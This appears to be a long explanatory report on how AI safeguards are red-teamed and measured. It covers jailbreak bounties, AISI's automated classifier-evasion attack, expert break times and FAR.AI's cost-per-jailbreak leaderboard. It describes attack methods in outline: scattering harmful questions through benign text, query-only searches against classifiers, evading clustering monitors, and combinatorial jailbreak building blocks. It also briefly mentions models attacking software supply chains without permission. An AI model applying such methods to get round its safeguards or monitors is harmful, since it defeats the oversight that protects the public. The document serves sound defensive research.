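None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions. Nine succeeded on more than six, but none succeeded on more than five if the answers had to be fully as detailed as an unprotected model's. Over 30 reports got an answer to the easiest question, and only four got one to the hardest. Many of the best reports took advantage of the marking by using innocently reworded questions or getting very long answers that happened to include enough of the expected facts.

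The public demonstration ran from 3 to 10 February 2025 and used eight questions about chemical weapons. A grading program compared each participant's answer with one from an unprotected model and showed participants whether theirs had passed. Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days, but four entrants did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged that one of them, a team of two, had a universal jailbreak, a single technique that worked on all eight questions. Another came close but had to supply parts of the last answer. The other two did not meet the criteria for a universal jailbreak.

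| | Private bounty | Public demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Two months | Seven days |
| Participants | 183 active | 339 |
| Estimated hours | 4,720 | 3,700 |
| Questions to answer with one technique | 10 | 8 |
| Universal jailbreaks | 0 | 1 |
| Total paid | $95,000 | $55,000 |

Later accounts sometimes confuse the bounty with the demonstration, for example by attaching the bounty's $15,000 reward to the demonstration's 3,700 hours. The demonstration had its own prizes of $10,000 for the first entrant to pass every level and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic later added money for the other two.

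Anthropic points out that the demonstration was easier than a real attack in two ways. A criminal without expert knowledge has no grading program and can check an answer only by trying to follow it. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, but in normal operation it could have investigated people who kept triggering them and fixed the weaknesses those people found.

### What hours without a success can show

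The figure of 4,720 hours for the bounty is an estimate from usage logs. Sharma and colleagues divided time into fixed-length blocks and counted the blocks in which each person used the system. With ten-minute blocks, for example, queries at 10:02, 10:07 and 10:31 would count as 20 minutes. They then adjusted the total using participants' reports, which may overstate their hours. The 90% confidence interval runs from 3,242 to 7,417 hours.

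Suppose that testers find universal jailbreaks at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per hour. The chance of finding none in $T$ hours is then

$$P(0)=e^{-\lambda T},$$

which falls to 5% when $\lambda T$ is about 3. By this calculation, 4,720 hours without a success make it unlikely that such people would find more than one universal jailbreak per 1,570 hours. At the low end of the interval, it is one per 1,080 hours. The demonstration produced one in 3,700 hours. At that rate, a bounty of 4,720 hours would still find nothing 28% of the time, so the two results do not show that either system was stronger.

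The rate is unlikely to be constant, however, because hours split among many people are not equivalent to the same number of hours worked by one person. The demonstration's 3,700 hours come to about 11 per participant. If a jailbreak takes one skilled person 30 hours of connected work, a thousand people who each try for ten hours may never find it, despite working 10,000 hours in total. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), the paper on the system's successor, reports four universal jailbreaks from further testing of the older generation. The people who found them reported taking 27 hours on average, which is much closer to the time a capable attacker would need than the thousands of hours in the headlines.

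A count of zero also depends on what counts as a successful jailbreak. Willison was disappointed that Anthropic had asked for a universal jailbreak, because one that worked on only some of the questions would still have exposed a worrying gap. Sharma and colleagues argue that making a weapon takes many steps and that a non-expert needs reliable help with nearly all of them. Based on their most successful tester, they assume that an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. For a ten-step process, the chance of getting all ten answers is then $0.6^{10}$, or about 0.6%. They present this as an illustration, and it probably understates the risk, because the steps aren't independent and an attacker may already know some of them or find them elsewhere.

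Even a perfect test record would apply only to the system tested. One bounty report looked like a universal jailbreak until Anthropic discovered that a software error was letting through up to 128 tokens after the classifier flagged an answer. Attacking the classifiers also can't show where a company has failed to switch them on. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors.

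### An automated attack for $330

The UK government's AI Security Institute replaced most of this human work with a program. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, February 2026) reports attacks on the classifiers that screened for biological misuse on Claude Sonnet 4.5, as they stood on 27 November 2025, and on OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5, as it stood on 6 and 7 November. The program learned only whether the classifier had blocked each query.

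| | Anthropic's classifiers | OpenAI's input classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of queries | $330 | $210 |
| Number of queries | 660,000 | 800,000 |
| Average score | 25.5% | 75.6% |
| Best score in 50 queries per question | 39.9% | 94.3% |

The score is the share of points an answer earned on a marking scheme for specific technical details, so it isn't an attack success rate. Without the attack, the score was zero on both systems. The averages leave out queries that produced no answer. Further prompting to get fuller answers from Claude raised the average on Anthropic's system to 68% and the best score to 80.4%. The researchers used different questions for the two companies, so the table can't be used to rank them.

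The attack works on questions the program did not use in its search, which makes it universal. Anthropic confirmed that the attack would have met the standard for its bounty programme. The company knew of no earlier fully automated attack that had beaten these classifiers without inside information.

The $330 covers only the queries. The method took months of research and development, according to *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, the UK AI Security Institute's shorter account for general readers. A researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with the institute's help. Davies and colleagues also withheld some details. They watched experienced engineers try to rebuild the attack from the published paper and concluded that doing so would take substantial further research.

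Inventing the attack therefore took far more effort than running it. Anyone able to invent it is also much more skilled than the people Anthropic designed the classifiers to stop. The program dealt only with the classifiers, and the researchers used a simple human-written jailbreak to overcome the model's own refusals.

The institute used accounts that were exempt from bans, which matters a great deal for an attack of this size. If the classifier flagged half of the 660,000 queries and the company closed every account after 100 flags, the attacker would use up 3,300 accounts. Obtaining those would probably be harder than paying $330. The flag rate and the ban threshold are invented, but Davies and colleagues agree that the flags would lead to bans on a range of systems under realistic conditions.

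### Looking at many queries together

A classifier that assesses each query separately can't detect that it has just blocked thousands of slight variations of the same query. It responds to the attacker's program every time, so the search can continue until something gets through. Davies and colleagues think better classifiers of this kind could slow the attack but probably couldn't prevent it. A company can sometimes block a particular technique very effectively. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that a classifier on Claude Fable 5 stops one known jailbreak in over 99% of cases. But an automated search can produce new jailbreaks.

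The researchers therefore recommend batch-level monitoring, which looks for suspicious patterns across many queries. The attack's hundreds of thousands of similar attempts are easier to notice than one good jailbreak. Anthropic and OpenAI received the results at least six weeks before publication, reproduced the attack and have developed measures against it.

Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026) tested such monitoring in *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking*. Their monitor groups similar queries and has a second model read each group. On 35 harmful requests, it cut the success rate of the institute's attack from 77% to zero and that of a rewriting attack from 80% to 9%. The team, which included members of the institute, then adapted both attacks to the monitor and reached success rates of up to 100%.

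The result resembles what Nasr and colleagues found with most of their twelve defences. The tests favoured the attacker. The monitor had no information about accounts, and in one of the adapted attacks the attacker knew exactly how the monitor was set up. A request also counted as a success once it got past the monitor, whether or not a model would have given a useful answer. The tests don't show what happens when a company combines this kind of monitoring with account histories and bans.

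Anthropic runs more powerful classifiers offline to look for jailbreak attempts that its real-time classifiers may have missed. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer layer in which Claude assesses each conversation right after replying. On Claude Fable 5, with false alarms on 1% of conversations, this method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier rated potentially harmful and 94% of the high-priority ones. These percentages don't count harmful conversations that both methods missed, but the assessments have revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not found.

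Monitoring across queries also requires storing them, but some businesses don't let Anthropic store their data. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* that in November the company released a test version of a tool for these customers. It looks for misuse spread over many requests while the conversations stay in the customer's own cloud.

### Constitutional Classifiers++

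Anthropic described the successor to its original classifiers in January 2026. The older system judged questions and answers separately. Testers had exploited this by scattering a harmful question through harmless text, or by getting a disguised answer that made sense only alongside the question. These techniques also made Claude less capable. On a difficult science exam, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, 49% with one technique and 32.3% with another.

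The first change was an exchange classifier, which evaluates the answer together with the question. This was safer but took 50% more compute. Anthropic then added a classifier that needed less compute to screen all traffic and pass on only what looked suspicious. In the final system, a probe does the screening. It adds almost no computation because it reads activations that Claude has already computed. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on one open-weight model would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate model. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system combines the two scores.

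The probe has to judge unfinished answers, which causes a problem in training. Two conversations may begin identically and harmlessly, with only one turning harmful later. Ordinary training would push the probe's estimate for the shared opening towards 50%. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by giving each position $t$ in the text a weight

$$w_t=\frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'}e^{\bar z_{t'}/\tau}},$$

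where $\bar z_t$ is the probe's score, averaged over the last 16 tokens, and $\tau$ is a constant that they set to 1. A score of 3 then gets about 400 times the weight of a score of −3. Training therefore concentrates on the places where the probe sees danger and mostly ignores a harmless opening. The averaging keeps a single odd token from having much influence.

Testers attacked all four designs in turn. In the table, a high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to at least six of eight questions, each with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answer. Computing use is shown relative to the older system, which is set at 100.

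| System | Computing cost | Traffic refused | Test queries | High-risk vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older system | 100 | 0.073% | 695,000 | 13 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 226,000 | 2 |
| Two-stage system | 27.8 | 0.036% | 569,000 | 5 |
| Final system | 3.5 | 0.050% | 198,000 | 1 |

The clearest improvement is the reduction in added computing. Anthropic estimates that the new system adds about 1% for Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 system. It also reports an 87% drop in refusals, but that figure compares the new refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38-percentage-point rise in the original study. The older system in the table had a refusal rate of 0.073%, which makes the drop about a third.

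The gain in security is less certain. Over an estimated 1,736 hours, testers found one high-risk vulnerability in the final system, after 30 hours of work, and no universal jailbreak. At the two-stage system's rate, 198,000 queries would produce 1.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, with a 48% chance of one or none. Even at the older system's rate, that chance would be 12%. The count suggests an improvement but is too small to establish one. The questions and rewards also changed between rounds.

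The bounty programme's results made the two-stage system look more secure than it was. In 569,000 queries, no participant found a jailbreak that made the model answer every question in as much detail as an unprotected model would. Expert red-teamers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the system, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

The institute's attack probably faced a version older than the final system, because Anthropic began testing that system on live traffic four days later, on 1 December 2025. Anthropic's researchers have since run the same attack on the company's deployed classifiers, including the newer exchange type. Their paper, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, reports that the attack evaded the classifiers on 92 to 100% of 25 harmful biology prompts, depending on which of three Claude models they were protecting, and reduced the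 models' performance by less than 5%.

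## How long government testers need to break each new model

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that built the automated attack on Anthropic's and OpenAI's classifiers, more often reports how long its own experts take to break a system. It has tested more than 30 advanced AI systems since November 2023, and it shares its findings with developers so that they can fix the problems. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) covers the first two years of this work. By then its testers had found a universal jailbreak for every system they had tried.

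### What the clock measures

AISI calls a jailbreak universal if it works across a range of malicious requests to a given model. In the conference talk *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team, compares it to a recipe. Anyone who has the recipe can keep getting harmful and accurate information out of the model, whereas many jailbreaks posted online only make a model say something offensive once. The recipe has to keep working over the many exchanges that serious misuse requires.

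The point at which timing stops differs slightly between comparisons. In the report's main comparison, timing stops when an expert has an attack that makes the model comply with a high proportion of harmful requests. In the comparisons between subjects, companies and types of access, the answers must also be nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. This test is stricter because a jailbroken model can comply and still get the facts wrong. AISI warns that compliance alone doesn't show whether a novice could use the answers.

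The published times must start when the testers begin work on a particular model, because one of them is only 10 minutes, for an attack that was already public. That figure excludes the time spent inventing the attack and the years the testers spent developing their skills.

### From 10 minutes to seven hours

AISI's best-known result compares two unnamed leading systems released six months apart. Both tests used requests about biological misuse. Testers broke the first system in 10 minutes using a publicly known jailbreak. The second took them more than seven hours because they had to develop a new jailbreak. AISI describes this as about 40 times as much expert effort.

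The two times measure different work, because the testers only had to find and apply a published attack for the first system but had to invent one for the second. Without the published attack, the first system would have taken longer to break and the increase would have been smaller. A company could produce a large part of the increase just by blocking jailbreaks that are already public. That would still be worth doing, because people with little expertise depend on published attacks. AISI expects a novice would need far longer than seven hours to develop an attack like the second.

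There was one test of each system, so luck could also have played a part. Suppose, as in the calculation for Anthropic's bounty, that testers find universal jailbreaks at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per hour. If two systems are equally hard to break, the chance that the second takes at least $r$ times as long as the first is

$$P(T_2\ge rT_1)=\int_0^\infty \lambda e^{-\lambda t}\,e^{-\lambda rt}\,dt=\frac{1}{1+r}.$$

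The first factor in the integral is the probability density for breaking the first system at time $t$, and the second is the probability that the other system is still unbroken at time $rt$. Seven hours is 42 times 10 minutes, so $r = 42$ and the integral equals one in 43, or about 2%. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain the whole increase, although AISI presumably chose this pair because the contrast was striking.

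By the same formula, a small difference in the time taken to break two systems is weak evidence that one is harder to break. If they are equally hard, the chance that their times differ by a factor of at least $r$ is $2/(1+r)$, since either could take longer to break. For a factor of two, that is 67%. Real search times probably vary less, because inventing any new jailbreak takes some minimum amount of work, but a single test per system can still detect only large differences.

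### Strong in biology, weak elsewhere

The time testers need to break a model depends heavily on what they ask it for. Davies says that on one model, testers needed about five hours to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harmful request.

Companies have put a lot of work into biology, but a monitoring model trained to recognise dangerous biology doesn't protect against fraud. AISI adds that a subject with few harmless uses is easier to defend, because the company can block more of it without hindering ordinary customers. Protection was uneven even within a subject, and models answered some malicious requests without a jailbreak.

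This helps explain why public reports about jailbreaks contradict each other. A company can truthfully publish good results on biological misuse, and on release day somebody can post a screenshot of the same model producing abuse.

Break times also vary between companies. Among the latest models at the time of Davies's talk, some took his team about 30 minutes to break and others about five hours. If two models were equally hard to break, single tests would still differ by a factor of ten or more 18% of the time, so the times alone are fairly weak evidence that some models are harder. But AISI also found that some systems fell to basic jailbreaks anyone could find, while others took specialists many hours. According to AISI, the difference usually comes from how much a company spends on building and testing its defences, and which systems it chooses to give the strongest ones.

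Open-weight models are among the quickest to break, because users can remove the safeguards and the developer cannot fix copies already downloaded. The summary published with Davies's talk describes them as 15 times easier to compromise than closed models. In AISI's comparison, however, they took about as long to break as closed models from less careful companies, or as well-defended models asked about a subject their developers had neglected. Keeping a model closed therefore adds little protection if the developer does not use the extra control to defend it.

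One remaining defence for open-weight models is to remove dangerous material from the training data, so that a jailbroken model has less harmful knowledge to reveal. In October 2026, AISI reported that this filtering worked in open-weight protein models, which are not language models, but that further training could undo its effect.

Easily altered models also limit what strong safeguards on closed models can achieve. The cost of building a system with a given ability falls quickly, so someone will eventually release a model that has the ability but no safeguards. AISI argues that safeguards on the best models are still useful because they create an "adaptation buffer", a period in which governments and others can prepare. In July 2026, it found that leading open-weight models matched the cybersecurity abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier, so the buffer for cybersecurity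 may be quite short.

### Why smarter models are not much safer

When Davies started working on jailbreaks, some people thought models would become hard to fool once they were clever enough to understand what was going on. AISI checked this with data from a public contest to attack AI agents, which it ran with Gray Swan. It compared the average success rate of selected attacks on each model with that model's score on GPQA, a difficult science exam.

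The relation was weak. In a straight-line fit, exam scores accounted for just under a tenth of the variation in robustness ($R^2 = 0.097$, a correlation of about 0.31). More capable models tended to be a little more robust, but Davies describes the changes as undramatic compared with the 40-fold increase in the timed tests.

Capability could still have an effect despite a low $R^2$, which means that the models scatter widely around the line. They would do so if some companies worked much harder on safeguards than others. The contest also used different tasks and attackers from the timed tests, so its results are only loosely comparable with the 40-fold increase.

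The model that took five hours to break in biology and 10 minutes in other subjects is better evidence for AISI's conclusion that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on the effort and resources companies invest in them. It was equally capable in both tests, which rules out a difference in general capability and leaves targeted work on biology as a possible explanation for the gap. AISI credits the gains in biology to extra safety training, real-time monitoring such as Anthropic's classifiers, and faster repair of universal jailbreaks.

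The contest data also count somewhat against the prediction by Panfilov and colleagues that people working unaided will find very few jailbreaks as models become more capable than they are. They based it on language models attacking one another. In the contest, where the attackers were human, more capable models were only slightly safer.

### GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6

In 2026, the published times shifted from biology safeguards to cybersecurity safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) reports that AISI's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for the model's cyber safeguards. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied, including those where the model acted as an agent over many turns.

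OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times. AISI could not verify that the final version worked, because the version it received had a configuration problem. OpenAI says the final version blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak from its other external testing. But those were different attacks, so this doesn't show whether OpenAI had fixed the weakness AISI found.

OpenAI itself made a much larger effort to find universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6, released in July. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports more than 700,000 A100-equivalent GPU-hours of automated search. A thousand Nvidia A100 chips would take about 29 days to do that much work. The search combined several methods, including reinforcement learning.

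OpenAI tested the best jailbreak from this search on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. An attacker has to keep getting past the safeguards over hundreds of actions to succeed. With blocking turned off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak hardly affected its ability. With blocking on, the jailbroken model solved 10.0% of the tasks at first, and none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards.

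The zero applies only to that one attack. AISI tested GPT-5.6 in several rounds before launch, with OpenAI making repairs in response, and found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, often within hours. Some worked for long tasks, such as finding security flaws and writing code to exploit them, and seemed to leave the model's abilities intact. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block the specific attacks AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

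OpenAI had not expected to eliminate universal jailbreaks. It thinks some probably exist for any model, and aims to make finding them take considerable time and effort. Its 700,000 GPU-hours of searching don't measure how hard the remaining attacks are to find. An automated search can use a lot of computing on variations of the approaches it was built to explore, while a person who gets nowhere can try something else. AISI's testers also had help that OpenAI's customers don't get.

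Misuse may also be harder to block in cybersecurity than in biology. AI companies want to help people find flaws in their own software, and much of that work resembles an attack. On OpenAI's own sets of difficult examples, the GPT-5.6 monitoring system caught 94.8% of the risky biology cases but only 80.6% of the cyber ones. The two sets contain different examples, so the rates are only roughly comparable, but the gap fits AISI's observation about subjects with many harmless uses.

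### GPT-6 Astra and Claude

The system card for GPT-6 Astra, from September, gives no new figure for how long testers needed to break the model. OpenAI reports about 200,000 GPU-hours for one part of its automated search. This doesn't show a reduction from 700,000, because it counts only the computing used by the target model, not the attacking models. OpenAI also says that its newer attackers achieve more with the same computing. The search found more jailbreaks that got the model to help write exploits, and OpenAI added protections against them.

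Four private red-teaming companies found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which required an attack to unlock behaviour that the company's policies forbid and leave the model able to do the work. That is a better result than for GPT-5.6, but the testers were different. The card's account of jailbreak testing includes no result from AISI, which had broken the previous model in every round. AISI did publish work on Astra and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in September and October, but it covered a separate problem, the models attacking software supply chains without permission.

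Government testers have also broken the safeguards of earlier Claude models. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes a universal jailbreak that disguised harmful exchanges so that the company's usual detection methods missed them. Anthropic responded by rethinking the design of its safeguards instead of blocking only that attack.

The closest figure for a later Claude system comes from Anthropic's own programme, where testers found one high-risk vulnerability in the newest classifiers in about 1,700 hours of work. The later system may well be stronger than the one AISI broke in seven hours, but the two figures count different things. The 1,700 hours include the work of all the testers, even those who found nothing, while AISI's times cover only the work that led to a successful attack.

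### Whether the times form a trend

| System | Subject | Expert time | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier system in AISI's report | Biology | 10 minutes | Already public |
| System released six months later | Biology | Over 7 hours | New |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 hours | Developed for the test |
| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | Often within hours | Several, found in every round |

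The first two rows of the table support an improvement in biology. The last two cover another subject, so they cannot show that progress then stopped. AISI had already found that breaking a single model could take hours in one subject and minutes in another. The difference between six and seven hours is not meaningful, because each figure comes from one test.

The testers have also improved. Davies says that each time defenders make progress, his team develops more sophisticated attacks, and he expects attacks to keep getting more complex. If a new model takes three times as much work to break but the team works three times as fast, the time needed to break it will stay the same. OpenAI describes the same effect among the private teams it hires, who learn more about its models and policies with each launch. AISI could estimate this effect by having newly hired experts repeat some of the tests.

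Testers rely on their tools as well as their skill. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times report, describes a system that refused to explain how to make a lethal mixture. The team used their own algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts, and it eventually gave a detailed recipe. An hour of expert time spent running such a program is hardly comparable to an hour spent typing prompts by hand, but the published times don't separate the two.

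Help from developers shortens the times further. During the GPT-5.6 tests, AISI's experts could read the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, knew the exact wording of OpenAI's policies and saw immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. A criminal sees only an answer or a refusal. The institute's automated attack on classifiers succeeded with only that information, but it took hundreds of thousands of queries. An outsider with the same skill would therefore probably need longer than the published times, though nobody has measured how much longer.

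The times for new attacks apply only to the people who find them, not to anyone who reuses them later. Davies calls time "a pretty rough metric" and says his team is working on better ones.

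## What it costs to find a reliable jailbreak: four models compared

AISI tested different models on different dates and subjects, so its times are weak evidence of which company has better safeguards. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, ran the same set of attacks on four companies' leading models in July 2026 and measured the cost in dollars. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) reports that hundreds of the attacks worked reliably on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none worked reliably on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

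### Attacks assembled from parts

Most jailbreaks combine several techniques. Timm and colleagues collected 67 of these techniques from research papers, code repositories and online forums, and added a few of their own. Twenty-three of the 67 carry the harmful request and can work as attacks alone. Another 21 add something around the request, 17 change its form, and six are fixed messages to send after the model's first reply. The researchers rewrote most of the published techniques because companies tend to block the exact wording of well-known attacks.

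Each attack uses one of the 23 blocks that carry the request, any number of the 21 additions, at most one change of form and sometimes a follow-up. Each addition can be included or left out, so the additions alone give about two million possibilities. There are more than 100 million valid combinations, far too many to run them all.

The team therefore drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer assembled 500 more. Both sets used the 23 blocks that carry the request about equally often, so the expert's judgement could affect only which other blocks went with them. The expert did not tailor the attacks to any model or subject.

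All the attacks are static. Some send a second or third message, but its wording is the same whatever the model has replied.

### 360 requests and three rounds of testing

The harmful requests cover chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear threats, explosives, and cyberattacks, with 72 requests in each domain. Half are technical questions that state no purpose, chosen because hardly anyone would have a harmless reason to ask them. Two outside specialists reviewed each of these. The other half are less technical and make the harmful purpose obvious.

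The researchers first sent each model every request ten times without a jailbreak. Fable 5 never complied. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini each gave a harmful answer to one of the 360 requests, and Grok gave harmful answers to 15.

Timm and colleagues screened 1,500 attacks in three rounds, separately for each model and domain, because running them all on all 360 requests would have cost too much. An attack passed the first round if it worked on at least four of eight requests, and the second if it worked on at least half of 24 others. In the last round, they tried it on all 72 requests in the domain and called it a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 54 (75%).

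The first round saves so much money because eight requests are enough to throw out most of the useless attacks and lose very few of the good ones. An attack that works on one request in ten has only a 0.5% chance of succeeding on four or more of the eight, while one that works on three in four has a 97% chance.

### Hundreds of jailbreaks or none

The table counts attacks that were universal in at least one of the five domains.

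| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random attacks | Universal, of 500 expert attacks | Average cost per jailbreak, random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 (estimated bound) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 (estimated bound) |

The averages of $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini are the amounts spent on queries divided by the number of jailbreaks found. Multiplying each average by the number of jailbreaks gives total spending of about $3,700 for Grok and $5,000 for Gemini. The averages therefore differ mostly because more attacks worked on Grok, and only a little because the queries to Gemini cost more in total.

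The expert's set was half the size of the random one, so comparing raw counts understates how much expertise helped. An expert attack was 12 times as likely as a random one to be universal on Grok (77% against 6.3%) and 26 times as likely on Gemini (46% against 1.8%). Expert attacks were also more likely to work in several domains. But across the ten combinations of these two models with the five domains, both sets tended to succeed most often in the same ones (the rank correlation between their success rates was 0.93). The expert seems to have exploited the same weaknesses more efficiently, without finding new ones.

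No attack was universal in biology on any of the four models. Ten of the expert's attacks had worked in biology on Grok 4.3, the predecessor of Grok 4.5. Its maker, SpaceXAI, had evidently fixed this by Grok 4.5, but the newer model did no better than Grok 4.3 in the other four domains.

One reason may be that the services block some requests before the model can answer them. When requests were sent without a jailbreak, Google's service blocked 97 to 100% of those in biology this way, but none in cyber. Grok's service blocked over 80% in biology and none in cyber. The rates were above 80% in both domains for GPT-5.6 Sol and 100% in every domain for Fable 5. Blocking can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI's service stopped less than 3% of the chemistry requests at this stage and GPT-5.6 Sol still withstood every chemical attack.

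Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, discusses the gap in *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview on the Cognitive Revolution podcast. He says companies started with biology because their voluntary commitments concentrated on it, and that safeguards take about a year to refine before they are ready for use. Dangerous questions are also easier to identify in biology than in chemistry, where the names of weapons are in published treaties and the sensitive part is manufacturing, which has much in common with ordinary industry. This agrees with AISI's view that subjects with few harmless uses are easier to defend.

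FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), overstates the result for Grok when it says that $58 was enough for an attack that worked in every domain tested. The $58 is the average cost of an attack that was universal in at least one domain, and none of these attacks was universal in biology.

### How far to trust the scoring

Each answer had to pass three automated checks. The first tested whether the answer really helped with the harmful task, and the second whether it dealt with the original request. The third scored it against a list of harmful details that a full answer might contain. To pass, the answer needed at least half of the available marks.

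To test these checks, members of FAR.AI's red team labelled 600 answers by hand, then reviewed every label that differed from the software's. The software agreed with the final labels 89% of the time. It wrongly counted 2.3% of the non-jailbreaks as jailbreaks and missed 23.6% of the actual jailbreaks.

Wrong passes matter much less here than in Best-of-N. A jailbreak needs 54 passes out of 72 to count as universal, and at this error rate a useless attack would get about two.

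The missed jailbreaks matter much more. If the software misses 23.6% of successes regardless of the attack, even an attack that works on every request will score only 76% on average, barely above the threshold. In biology it missed a third, so a perfect attack would score about 67% and fail. The misses can't be spread that evenly across attacks, because ten attacks passed in biology on Grok 4.3. Still, the software probably rejected some attacks that should have counted, so the absence of universal biology jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 and Gemini is weaker evidence than it looks.

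The zeros for Anthropic and OpenAI are less open to this doubt. The hand-labelled answers included 100 each from two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. After the second look, none of these 200 answers was a real jailbreak, so there were none for the software to miss.

None of the checks tested whether the answers were correct. Timm and colleagues argue that this omission is unlikely to change the comparison, because newer models lose little of their ability when jailbroken, as Anthropic's researchers found with their 28 jailbreaks.

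### From a count to a price

An average cost per jailbreak is not quite what an attacker would want to know. Somebody who needs only one can stop at the first success, and 60 slight variations of one idea are not 60 separate weaknesses. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimate what an attacker with their tools would spend to find one universal jailbreak in a given domain:

$$\text{cost} = \bar c\,\bigl[K_1+\bar s\,(K-K_1)\bigr]\cdot\frac{|V|}{\sum_v w_v}\cdot\frac{N_{\text{ind}}}{N_{\text{eff}}}.$$

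$\bar c$ is the average price of one attempt, and the square brackets contain the average number of attempts spent on each candidate attack. Every candidate gets a screening test of $K_1=8$ attempts, and the share $\bar s$ that pass go on to a full test of $K=103$ attempts. This is the number needed to distinguish an attack that works 85% of the time from one that works 75% of the time, with a 5% risk of accepting the weaker one and a 20% risk of rejecting the stronger one.

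The next factor is the number of candidates the attacker has to go through. $|V|$ is the size of the pool, and $w_v$ is the chance that candidate $v$ passes both tests.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an attempt costs 5 cents and 10% of candidates pass the screening. Each candidate then takes $8+0.1\times95=17.5$ attempts on average, which cost about 88 cents. If the values of $w_v$ add up to 20 in a pool of 1,000, the attacker tests about 50 candidates and spends about $44.

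The last factor raises the price when the successful attacks resemble one another. The overlap $\rho_{uv}$ between two attacks is the number of building blocks they share divided by the number of different blocks in the two together, leaving out any that every candidate contains. Two attacks of three blocks each that share two blocks have four different blocks between them, so their overlap is 0.5. The correction is

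$$\frac{N_{\text{ind}}}{N_{\text{eff}}}=\frac{\sum_{u,v} w_u w_v\,\rho_{uv}}{\sum_v w_v^2}.$$

This comes to $1+9\rho$ for ten equally good attacks in which every pair has overlap $\rho$. It ranges from 1 if the attacks have nothing in common to 10 if they are all the same. With an overlap of 0.5 it is 5.5, which raises the $44 to about $240.

If 20 candidates in 1,000 work, an attacker who draws at random from this pool needs about 50 draws on average to find the first, however similar the 20 are. The correction is based on the idea that similar successes are harder to find than varied ones, which isn't true for this attacker. It makes more sense as an allowance for attackers with a different set of blocks, who may lack the one that all the successes depend on. Similarity also matters for repair, since a developer may be able to stop ten similar attacks with one fix.

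The formula gives these estimates:

| Domain | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 |
| Biological | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 |
| Cyber | $206 | $581 |

The individual prices depend heavily on the assumptions. Without the screening test, they would be about five to eleven times as high. According to the launch post, Grok is weakest in the cyber domain, at $24 per jailbreak, but under the formula, cyber is the most expensive of the four domains in which Grok failed. The order of the models is much more stable. When Timm and colleagues varied the settings one at a time, Grok was always the cheapest to break, followed by Gemini.

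FAR.AI's headline claim is that the cost of breaking a model varies more than a hundredfold. It gets this figure by comparing a simple average, $58, with a bound calculated from the formula. If we use the formula for both, Grok's median over the five domains is $164, and the gap is still very large, at least 87-fold.

These prices cover only queries. They assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's building blocks, software, requests and scoring system, which took a team of specialists to make. The first round alone sent each model 60,000 harmful requests, which could get an ordinary customer's account closed. Gleave thinks bans are a weak obstacle now, because people can buy accounts from resellers, and suggests that companies require a minimum deposit to make new accounts more expensive.

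### What no successes in 1,000 can rule out

For a model with no universal jailbreaks, the sum of the $w_v$ is close to zero, so the formula gives a nearly infinite price. Timm and colleagues replace the sum with $-\ln 0.05$ (about 3) and get $14,200. The 0.05 is the same 5% limit as in the calculation for Anthropic's bounty.

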